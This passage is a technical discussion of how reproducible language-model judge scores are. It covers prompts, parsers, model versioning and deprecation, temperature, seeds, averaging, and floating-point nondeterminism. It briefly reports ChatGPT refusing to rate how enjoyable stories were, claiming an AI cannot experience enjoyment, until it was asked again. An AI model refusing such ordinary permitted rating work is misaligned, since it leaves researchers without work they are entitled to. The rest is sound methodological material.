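Some of what must be held fixed is easy to overlook because software fills it in automatically. For example, a chat template that inserts today's date changes the model's input every day, even if the researcher's prompt stays the same. A chat website usually adds a system prompt that users cannot see, so Chiang and Lee could not have given a complete specification for ChatGPT, though they did report the dates of the two versions they used.

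One of their decoding settings, nucleus sampling with a value of 0.9, can change a judge's average score. With this setting, the program draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to 0.9. In the earlier example of a judge that gives a 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the 4 and the 3 add up to 0.9, so the program never draws a 5. After rescaling, the probabilities are two thirds for the 4 and one third for the 3, so the long-run average is 3.67 instead of 3.8. A team that copied the temperature but left out this limit would get higher scores on average.

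The best evidence on the effect of small differences in prompts comes from multiple-choice exams for language models. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five models on the same science questions in two common formats. In one, the program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. In the other, the prompt lists the answers with letters and the model chooses a letter. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first format and 72.4% in the second, while an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, about what guessing would achieve. Neither format was better for every model. Judging a story is a different task, but the input passes through the same kind of network, so there is no reason to assume that judges are unaffected.

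Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their exact code as well as the full prompt, because they consider the prompt alone insufficient. In the program they maintain for running such exams, one configuration file and the program's version number identify most of the choices. The averaging method can also matter. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, averaging over all questions and averaging over subjects give results that differ by several percentage points.

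The parser that extracts scores from a judge's replies must also be held fixed. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024) report in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* that relying entirely on a parser can change results by more than 10% on many tasks, compared with having people resolve the doubtful cases. Results also depend on how replies without a score are handled. When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT to rate how enjoyable stories were, it sometimes refused, writing that an AI cannot experience enjoyment, and they asked again until it gave a number. It also refused to rate two stories and three news headlines because of their content, and they left these out of the averages. Counting refusals as the lowest score would have produced different averages from the same replies.

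Some providers let users specify the format of the reply, such as a single field that must contain a whole number from 1 to 5. Little parsing is then needed, but the score can still differ between runs.

### Obtaining the same model

A judge with downloadable weights comes closest to satisfying the third premise. The researcher can publish the weights' location and a checksum, which is a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too, so another team can download the file and check that the weights are the same. Keeping a copy of the weights, if the licence allows it, also protects the evaluation from the developer's later decisions.

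To rerun the judge, the other team needs only a copy of the model, not knowledge of how the developer trained it. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues for a much stricter standard, in which outsiders could rebuild an AI system exactly from its published code, data and other ingredients. That would help someone investigate why a judge favours certain texts. Even with a copy of the model, scores may differ between types of hardware. Hatta cites guidance from the developers of PyTorch, a widely used software library, that training can be made repeatable on one platform and release but will not generally match exactly between ordinary processors and graphics processors. Scoring a text involves the same kinds of calculation.

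The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, so another team can use only the models the provider still offers. The provider's naming rules determine whether a model's name identifies fixed weights, and these rules are easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" names one fixed snapshot, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whose fixed name was "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Google also offers aliases that always lead to its latest stable model. If a paper gives only an alias, readers need the date of the evaluation and a record of which model the alias referred to that day to find out which model produced the scores.

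Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name stay the same, but it may change the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen them for safety and the logic that samples tokens. It warns that such updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. The sampling logic is the decoding rule in the first premise, so an essential part of the specification can change even when a user keeps the model name and prompt the same.

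Eventually the provider withdraws the model altogether. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic retired the Claude Opus 4.1 snapshot on August 5, 2026, one year after the date in its name. Anyone who used it as a judge in the spring of 2026 may have published the results after other researchers had lost access. Anthropic lists the loss of models for comparative studies as a drawback of retiring them. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but until it does, other researchers cannot rerun the judge.

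OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 follow on January 14, 2027, with three months' notice, half the current minimum for generally available models. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown. OpenAI also plans to close its service for storing reusable prompts and its evaluation tools on November 30, 2026. A team that kept its judging prompt only on OpenAI's servers could lose the prompt as well as the model.

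The program that Biderman and colleagues maintain can save every reply with its score, so that others can check the parser, recalculate the averages or apply a different rule for refusals without access to the model. But they cannot use the saved replies to score a new system's stories, so they cannot extend the original comparison.

### Settings that users can no longer choose

Users of a hosted model may be unable to set its temperature or seed, even while the model is available. In 2023 these were the standard controls for getting a repeatable score. Providers have since removed or restricted them on many of their newest models, most of which write out some reasoning before they answer.

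Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two settings that limit which tokens the model may draw from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026. A request that includes any of them produces an error. Under earlier versions of the API, Claude 4.7 and later models already rejected any value except the default. With Claude Fable 5.2, users choose one of five levels of effort, but the model determines when and how much to reason. The amount of text before the score can therefore vary between requests in a way that the user does not control.

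Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores a custom temperature instead of returning an error, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and its successor does the same. This is worse for a researcher than an error message, because old code that asks for temperature zero will still run, and the researcher may report in good faith that the judge used greedy decoding when it did not. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling determinism with the level of reasoning and a prescribed format for the reply. Neither fixes the random numbers, so the score can still change from one run to the next even if the format stays the same.

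One of OpenAI's two main interfaces still accepts a temperature between 0 and 2, but *Create chat completion* states that support for individual settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The interface also still accepts a seed, although OpenAI now marks it as deprecated, meaning that it advises against using it and may remove it. OpenAI never guaranteed that the seed would produce identical results, and promised only a "best effort". It also returned a fingerprint with each reply, a code, now deprecated as well, that identified the configuration of its servers. If two replies had different fingerprints, the user knew that something on the servers had changed, which might explain a different score.

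OpenAI recommends its other interface, Responses, for new projects. In a post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported finding no way to set a seed in Responses. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, gives the same warning about seeds and adds that replies generally become less repeatable as users raise the maximum length. This is a disadvantage for judges that explain or reason before scoring.

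For many current hosted models, the second premise fails along with the third, because nobody outside the company can hold the random numbers or the decoding rule fixed. But a team that runs downloadable weights on its own machines can set the temperature and seed. The best downloadable models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so a researcher may have to choose between a stronger judge and one that other people can rerun.

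### What researchers disclose

A complete specification is of no use to other teams unless somebody publishes it. Laskar and colleagues give figures from an earlier review, by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), of 212 papers that evaluated language models such as ChatGPT:

| What the paper provided | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 90.6% |
| Code | 53.3% |
| Both prompt and code | 50.0% |
| Model version | 29.3% |

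Most of these papers tested language models and only some used one as a judge, but reproducing a judge's scores requires the same information. At most 29.3% of the papers gave a full specification, because the rest did not identify the model. The true share is probably far lower, since the review did not count less familiar items, such as the serving software or hardware. Laskar and colleagues add that most studies do not release their parsers.

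Prompts are nonetheless much easier to find than the guidelines given to human raters. Only about a third of the human rating and labelling tasks that Kunilovskaya and colleagues surveyed came with published guidelines. The two reviews covered different kinds of papers, so the comparison is only rough. A plausible reason for the gap is that a researcher must write down the whole prompt before a model can judge anything, whereas people can receive some of their instructions in conversations that nobody records.

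Missing information about a model judge can also be harder to recover than missing information about human raters. If a paper omits the number of raters, its authors may still remember it. They are unlikely to remember which snapshot a model alias pointed to when they ran the evaluation, and unless they saved the metadata returned with each reply, only the provider may be able to tell them.

### Why the argument fails for people

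The same three premises can be applied to a teacher. The first might be true, since a rating may be a function of the story, the instructions and the complete state of the teacher's brain at that moment. But nobody can record or restore that state, and reading the story changes it. A teacher who rates a story for the second time has already read it once and may remember the first rating. Waiting several months makes the memory fade, but the teacher's brain will have changed in other ways by then. The second premise therefore fails for every human evaluation, however carefully the researcher documents it.

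The third premise fails because the original teachers may not be available when another laboratory asks them to take part again. They may have moved, lost interest or become too expensive. They also cannot work for ten laboratories at once, whereas each laboratory can run its own copy of a model judge's weights.

A researcher can hold fixed everything around the raters, including the instructions, the form, the order of the texts, the training and the recruitment rules. Another panel recruited in the same way should then give similar, though not necessarily identical, average scores, within a margin that shrinks as the panels grow. For many purposes, this is the conclusion a researcher wants. For example, someone who asks whether English teachers prefer one kind of story wants to know about English teachers generally, not just the three who answered the advertisement.

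Human evaluation has an advantage over a hosted judge here because researchers can draw new raters from the same population. A laboratory can still recruit three certified English teachers and give them Chiang and Lee's form, and the result will bear on the original finding. But text-davinci-003 is no longer available, and a newer OpenAI model is a different judge with its own severity. If the newer model scored the stories differently, nobody could rerun the old one to find out why.

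## Sampling variation: temperature, seeds and averaging

Even when a researcher fixes the weights and the prompt, a judge's score can change between runs because the model samples tokens at random. The researcher can lower the temperature, fix the seed, or run the judge several times and combine the scores. This choice affects both the score and how much it varies.

### What temperature does to a score

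Before applying the softmax function, the program divides every logit by the temperature T. The probability of token i is then

pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the logits as they are. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between them, so the most probable token becomes more probable still, and higher temperatures narrow the gaps. The formula fails at zero because it would divide by zero, so software switches to greedy decoding instead.

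Raising each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probabilities at temperature T, without needing the logits. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability and then rescaling.

Suppose a judge replies with only a number and, at temperature 1, rates a story 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The chance that two independent runs agree is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.0625 + 0.36 + 0.0225, or 44.5%.

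| Temperature | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3.90 | 0.62 | 44.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 3.91 | 0.43 | 68% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the variation but also raises the mean score from 3.90 to 4. The shift can be larger when two scores are almost equally likely. For example, a judge that gives a 3 with probability 0.45 and a 4 with probability 0.55 has a mean score of 3.55 at temperature 1 but always gives a 4 at temperature 0.

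Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. Miller's examples are models answering true-or-false questions, but the same arithmetic applies to a judge that passes or fails texts. Suppose the judge's probability of passing a text is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a collection, which gives a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, every text with a probability above one half passes and the rest fail, so the variance between texts triples to 1/4. Averaging repeated runs can reduce the noise from random draws, but it cannot undo this exaggeration of the differences between texts. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature zero also raises the overall pass rate from 67% to 75%.

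### What a seed fixes

A fixed seed makes a draw repeatable even when that draw is atypical. In the example, the story gets a 3 with about a quarter of all seeds. A researcher who happens to choose one of them will get a 3 on every rerun, and so will any team that copies the settings exactly, although a 4 is much more likely. Matching runs with the same seed don't show how much the score would change with another seed.

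How the program uses the seed also matters when it scores many stories. If it resets the random-number generator before each story and the score is the first token, the same random number selects every score. Depending on how the program orders the tokens, an unlucky number could select a low rating for many stories, and averaging over them would not cancel the error. If the generator continues from one story to the next without a reset, the errors are independent and tend to cancel. But each story's score then depends on its position in the sequence, so rescoring it alone may give a different result. Giving each story its own recorded seed avoids both problems.

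A researcher can also try several seeds and report only the result they like best. Running several seeds and publishing all the scores prevents this and shows how much the scores vary.

### Voting, averaging and expected ratings

The simplest way to combine several runs is a majority vote. With three runs of the example judge, at least two give a 4 about 65% of the time, only slightly more than the 60% chance from one run. In another 13.5% of cases all three scores differ, so there is no majority. With many more runs the result is almost always 4, the score that greedy decoding gives in a single run.

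Voting and greedy decoding can disagree, however, when the judge writes an explanation before its score, because taking the most probable token at every step does not always lead to the most probable score. Suppose a judge starts by discussing the plot in 40% of runs, the dialogue in 30% and the ending in 30%. After starting with the plot, it gives a 4 in 80% of cases and otherwise a 3. After either of the other openings, it gives a 3 in 90% of cases and otherwise a 4. Overall, it gives a 3 in 62% of runs, so a large vote would settle on 3. Greedy decoding always starts with the plot, the most probable opening, and gives a 4.

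Averaging keeps more information than voting because it includes the less likely scores, so the average in the example approaches 3.90 instead of 4. The standard deviation of an average of n independent runs is the standard deviation of one run divided by √n, so 20 runs reduce the example's 0.62 to 0.14. Halving that would take 80 runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a version that scores each of four competing answers eight times, requesting all eight runs for an answer in a single call, and selects the answer with the highest average.

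A researcher who can see the token probabilities can calculate this average, or expected rating, without sampling any scores. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) weighted the possible scores by their probabilities to address two problems. On some tasks one score, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominated the judge's ratings, so the ratings hardly varied between texts. The models also usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which produced many ties.

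GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20 replies at temperature 1. If five of the scores are 3, twelve are 4 and three are 5, the estimated probabilities are 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15, and the expected rating is 3.90, which is the average of the 20 scores.

On SummEval's news summaries, the weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4 and from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5. Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, was higher for GPT-4 without the weighting. Liu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because unweighted scores contain many ties, which inflate tau.

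Better evidence comes from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, which found that the mean of a judge's score distribution beat the mode (the most probable score) in most comparisons. When GPT-4o scored pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 9 without giving explanations, the modes tied for 17% of the pairs, and the means chose the better answer in 72% of those ties. Over all pairs, counting a tie as half right, accuracy was 84.0% with the modes and 88.0% with the means.

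Researchers still use the method in other fields. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o to rate a model's replies from 0 to 100 on how well they adhered to human values.

Token probabilities are less informative when an explanation precedes the score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asking GPT-4o to explain first reduced the average standard deviation of its score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. But the experiment used greedy decoding to generate only one explanation per judgment, and a different explanation might have led to a different score. Much of the randomness may have moved into the explanation, and only repeated runs can reveal it there. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model write general evaluation steps beforehand,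 putting them in the prompt and asking for scores only.

Setting the temperature to zero and averaging repeated runs can lead to opposite decisions. If the pass mark is 4, the example story passes at temperature zero but fails on its expected rating of 3.90. It passes 75% of the time on a single run at temperature 1, and even an average of 20 runs would reach 4 about 30% of the time.

### How much scores vary in practice

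Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three freely available models three times each, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. The models judged whether news summaries in the SummaC collection were factually consistent with their articles, and compared conversations from MT-Bench. The table gives each model's self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and its accuracy on SummaC, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries so that guessing scores 50%.

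| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% ± 2.1 | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% ± 0.5 | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% ± 0.3 | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Using more runs, up to ten in early tests, did not noticeably change self-agreement. This is expected, because more runs give a more precise estimate of a judge's consistency without changing it.

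Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that voting improves accuracy and that turning off sampling harms it. Their figures support the first conclusion much better than the second. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the vote was more accurate than the best of the three single runs. Greedy decoding was only 0.2 to 0.7 points less accurate than an average single run, which is within the usual variation between runs. The advantage of voting over greedy decoding makes sense for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, which reason before they answer. Llama was prompted for a single number. If it replied with nothing else, its vote should approach the greedy result as runs are added, and the three-point gap between the two may be chance.

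Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, used fewer texts and many more runs. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict for that question, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Verdicts were fairly stable on most questions, but for each judge, eight of the 29 had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

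These flip rates measure how often a run differs from the majority verdict. Two individual runs disagree more often than that, so Yagubyan's estimate that about one in seven verdicts would change in a rerun is too low. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, two runs differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

At temperature zero, with ten runs per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computers, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of answer order, which was random in every run. Judges often favour an answer because of its position. One question had a flip rate of 50% even at temperature zero, which is what a judge would produce if it always chose the answer in the same position.

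The wording of the prompt also affected the verdicts. Yagubyan compared the original prompt with a paraphrase on ten of the questions, using 20 runs of each prompt. The most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases, which more runs with one prompt would not have revealed.

In simulations using the recorded verdicts, a single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. A majority vote needed three runs to match it 90% of the time and 11 runs to match it 95% of the time. For the 15 questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure how many runs a vote needs to match the judge's own majority verdict, which may still be wrong.

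*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of judges. Its 14 models read short explanations of why a service had recommended a film, rated their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5, and gave a reason for each rating. Each judge rated everything once at temperature zero and five times at 0.3, which produced almost nine million usable ratings.

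Consistency at the low temperature of 0.3 varied widely between models. Three models (Gemma, Mistral and Phi) produced identical outputs in more than 70% of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half. Minimax was the least consistent, with identical outputs in 16.3% of cases and an average standard deviation of 0.51 points.

For most models, the average rating hardly depended on the temperature, and averaged over all models the differences were below 0.03 points. One model, Cogito, rated 0.42 points higher on average at a temperature of 0.3 than at zero. In the worked example, moving between these two temperatures changes the mean by only 0.04. A shift as large as Cogito's would require near-ties on many ratings, or a change in the text written before them. The second explanation is possible because each reply contained all six ratings with their reasons, so a randomly chosen word in the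 first reason could affect the five later ratings.

Newer judges can be much more consistent. In *LifeSearch*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 11 combinations of model and settings before choosing a judge for research reports. Experts had marked 20 reports against 402 specific requirements, each either met or not, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Each judge then marked the same reports three times. The table shows seven of the combinations.

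| Judge | Reasoning | Temperature | Same verdict in all three runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Default | 94.5% | 84.00% | 84.33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 0 | 98.0% | 83.50% | 83.33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | High | Default | 94.8% | 82.42% | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | Default | 91.3% | 81.43% | 81.84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 0 | 94.8% | 81.43% | 81.34% |
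| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0 | 97.0% | 78.61% | 78.61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Off | 0 | 99.0% | 75.62% | 75.62% |

Temperature zero made the judges more consistent with little or no loss of accuracy. Voting hardly helped. The largest gain in any combination was 0.42 points, fewer than two of the 402 verdicts. A vote can only correct verdicts that vary between runs, and these judges gave the same verdict in all three runs more than 90% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning was the most consistent of the eleven judges and the least accurate.

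### What repeated runs do to rankings

Scores for single texts can vary considerably while a system's average barely changes. If each of 200 stories has a standard deviation of 0.62, as in the example, and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of their average is 0.62 / √200, or 0.04. A lead of 0.3 points is then too large to attribute to sampling variation, even though most stories occasionally get a different score.

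*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test in which a judge scored 30 replies, ten at each of three widely spaced levels of flattery. The judge scored every reply five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. But levels this far apart are easy to rank, and averaging five scores removed much of the noise.

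Systems of similar quality are a harder test. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) benchmark 39 language models on tasks from German public administration. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores qualities such as factual correctness from 0 to 1. They called the judge ten times on each of 200 examples per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, depending on the quality.

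These intervals are narrow compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Dalerci and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers. The choice of questions also adds uncertainty, which alone was enough to make the top model in question answering statistically indistinguishable from 15 others.

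The judge in this experiment ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so random draws should not have affected its scores. The remaining variation has numerical causes on the provider's machines. When models from three companies scored the same outputs, the standard deviation between them was two to four times that between repeated calls to GPT-4o-mini. Averaging more calls to one judge would not reduce the difference between judges.

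### Why the measurements disagree

Some of these judges seem almost perfectly consistent and others close to arbitrary, partly because researchers measure consistency differently. Haldar and Hockenmaier report alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, while Wang and colleagues report the share of verdicts that were identical in three runs. If a judge gives pass-or-fail verdicts and uses both labels equally often, an alpha of 0.79 over three runs corresponds to identical verdicts on about 84% of the texts, and an alpha of 0.33 to about 49%, compared with 25% by chance. Even on the same measure, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1 were less consistent on SummaC than the judges in *LifeSearch*, which gave identical verdicts on 91% to 99% of the requirements.

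The task probably accounts for some of the remaining gap. The requirements in *LifeSearch* often name a particular figure, event or document, so the judge only has to check whether the report contains it. Judging which of two good conversations is better leaves much more room for doubt. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers close in quality, and the judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Verdicts on such pairs vary more than verdicts on a typical mix of good and bad answers.

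A narrow range of quality also lowers any measure that compares random variation with the differences between texts. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, the two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Scores within a question had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, but this accounted for 45% of the total variation. If the answers had varied more in quality, the same 0.6 points would have been a much smaller share.

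Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, drew five scores for each text and found that consistency also depends on the rating scale and the model. The table gives alpha for harmlessness ratings on four scales, one of which used five phrases, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", instead of numbers.

| Scale | Llama 2 (7B) at temperature 0.1 | Llama 2 (7B) at 0.4 | Llama 2 (7B) at 1 | GPT-4 at 1 |
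|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.951 | 0.841 | 0.683 | 0.954 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.997 | 0.954 | 0.801 | 0.961 |
| Five phrases | 0.854 | 0.582 | 0.366 | 0.835 |
| Yes or no | 0.957 | 0.777 | 0.532 | 0.881 |

GPT-4 at temperature 1 was more consistent on every scale than Llama 2 at 0.4, so the effect of a temperature setting on consistency depends on the model. If a model gives one score a probability of 0.99, even temperature 1 produces almost no variation. Comparisons between the scales are less exact, because alpha measures distance differently for numbers and for labels.

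The choice of grading scale can affect agreement with people more than the temperature does. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two LLM judges with human raters at temperatures of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Agreement hardly changed with temperature on any one scale. It varied more between scales and was highest on a scale from 0 to 5.

The effect of writing an explanation first is less clear. Haldar and Hockenmaier added an instruction to think step by step and ten worked examples, separately and together, and self-agreement changed by no more than about 0.015. But two of their three judges already reasoned before answering. In *LifeSearch*, turning reasoning off raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's share of identical verdicts at temperature zero from 94.8% to 97.0%, but lowered its accuracy by almost three points. But for GPT-4o, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment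 Distribution* found that rating without an explanation was slightly more accurate when the researchers used the mean. Long reasoning may help more with checking specific facts in a report than with forming an overall impression, but neither of the last two experiments tested this directly.

### Temperature zero or averaging

At temperature zero, a researcher needs only one call per text, and when a new prompt changes the scores, random draws are not the cause. The results from *LifeSearch* show that this setting need not reduce accuracy much when a judge is already consistent. *LifeSearch* chose Gemini 3.1 Pro with little reasoning at temperature zero, which had the highest accuracy of the 11 combinations, 84.25%, and gave identical verdicts on 98.8% of the requirements.

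But greedy decoding hides how close a decision was. A story with a 51% chance of a 4 and one with a 99% chance both get a 4 every time. Repeated runs at a higher temperature reveal the difference, so a researcher can send the doubtful cases to a person. Averaging their scores also separates texts that would otherwise tie. Lee and colleagues found that averaging five scores raised Llama 2's correlation with GPT-4's ratings of harmlessness from 0.42 to 0.52, but the more consistent Mistral gained only 0.01. The reference ratings came from another model, so these gains may not carry over to agreement with people.

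Yagubyan combines the two approaches by recommending at least ten runs at temperature zero, with the answers in random order each time. Changing the order makes the repeated runs useful because they average out any preference for a position. If every run used the same prompt, most would return the same verdict and add little.

Averaging can be as repeatable as greedy decoding when a team runs the judge on its own machines. If the team scores each text at temperature 1 with 20 recorded seeds, another team with the same setup can reproduce the 20 scores and their average. Calculating the expected rating from token probabilities requires no seeds and is the better choice when the judge gives its score first and the probabilities are available. Users of the newest hosted models often have neither option, since many of these models no longer accept a temperature or a seed. They can still average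 several runs, but another team will get a slightly different average.

How many runs to pay for depends on whether the researcher needs a system's average or the score of a single text. Miller splits the variance of an average over n texts, each scored K times, into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between texts + variance between runs / K) / n

Extra runs reduce only the variance between runs, while extra texts also reduce the variance between texts. In Miller's example of right-or-wrong scores with evenly spread difficulty, the variance between texts is 1/12 and the variance between runs averages 1/6. Scoring 200 texts twice gives an average score with a variance of 0.00083, whereas scoring 400 texts once takes the same number of calls and reduces the variance to 0.00063. A researcher comparing two systems should therefore add texts before adding runs, if more texts are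 available. An examiner deciding whether one essay passes has no other texts to add and can reduce the variation only by running the judge again.

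## Differences between runs at temperature zero

A judge's scores for the same text can still vary slightly at temperature zero, as they did in the flattery test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*. The variation doesn't come from random sampling, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers. Much of it comes from the computer's arithmetic, which on a shared server depends on how many other requests the computer is processing.

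### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The exact total is 1008.

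Many real models store their intermediate results in a similarly coarse format, the 16-bit bfloat16, which has a precision of between two and three decimal digits. Each logit depends on many long sums, and even a short sum can give many different results depending on the order of addition. In September 2025, Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals (Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

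Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change from one run to the next. For language models, He rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor adds the results from its parallel cores in whatever order they finish. The operations that a model needs to produce text almost never combine results that way, and repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data always gives exactly the same answer. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return the same replies.

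### How other requests change the arithmetic

A server rarely receives the same set of requests twice. It processes several requests together in a batch because a graphics processor is most efficient when it has a lot of work at once. The size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum, adding the numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between several cores and then add their partial results. In the example above, one core adding all the numbers gets 1000, but if a second core adds the two 4s separately, the total is 1010.

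The batch size depends on server traffic, which a user can neither see nor control. No text leaks from one request into another, but a judge can give a story a 4 when the server is busy and a 3 when it is quiet, even though the user sent the same request both times.

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another way earlier requests can affect later ones. To save work, servers keep the intermediate results for opening text that several requests share. A judge's requests usually share such text because they all start with the same instructions. The software groups the numbers differently depending on how much of a prompt it has already processed, so the arithmetic for the first story in an evaluation may differ slightly if the researcher scores it again at the end.

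*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of GPUs, or the batch size, can also change replies generated in bfloat16 with greedy decoding.

### When a near-tie changes the score

These differences are tiny, and they change a greedy judge's score only if two scores are almost equally probable. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. If exact arithmetic gave a logit of 20.04 for "4" and 19.98 for "3", and these were the only two candidates, "4" would have a probability of 51.5%. But both logits round to 20 in bfloat16, so the program has to break a tie. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang, a widely used serving program, picks the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is "3", the story gets a 3 instead of the 4 it would get with exact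 arithmetic.

Now suppose the server is busier and adds some numbers in a different order, which raises the logit for "4" from 20.04 to 20.07 before rounding. The new value is just past the midpoint between two bfloat16 values, so it rounds up to 20.125, and the story gets a 4. If the logits had been 22 and 20, giving "4" a probability of 88%, a change of this size would not have changed the score.

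Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran each exam question 50 times alongside other questions, using four models and four types of processor. The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9.

The softmax function explains the difference. If two tokens share nearly all the probability and the gap between their logits changes by a small amount δ, a token's probability p changes by about

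p(1 − p)δ

A change of 0.125 in a logit moves a probability of 0.50 by about three percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only a tenth of a point, so confident scores vary little between runs. Fu and colleagues found that larger batches increased the variation, while the type of processor and the size of the model, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, made little difference. They infer that models differ in consistency mainly because some are more often confident or write shorter replies.

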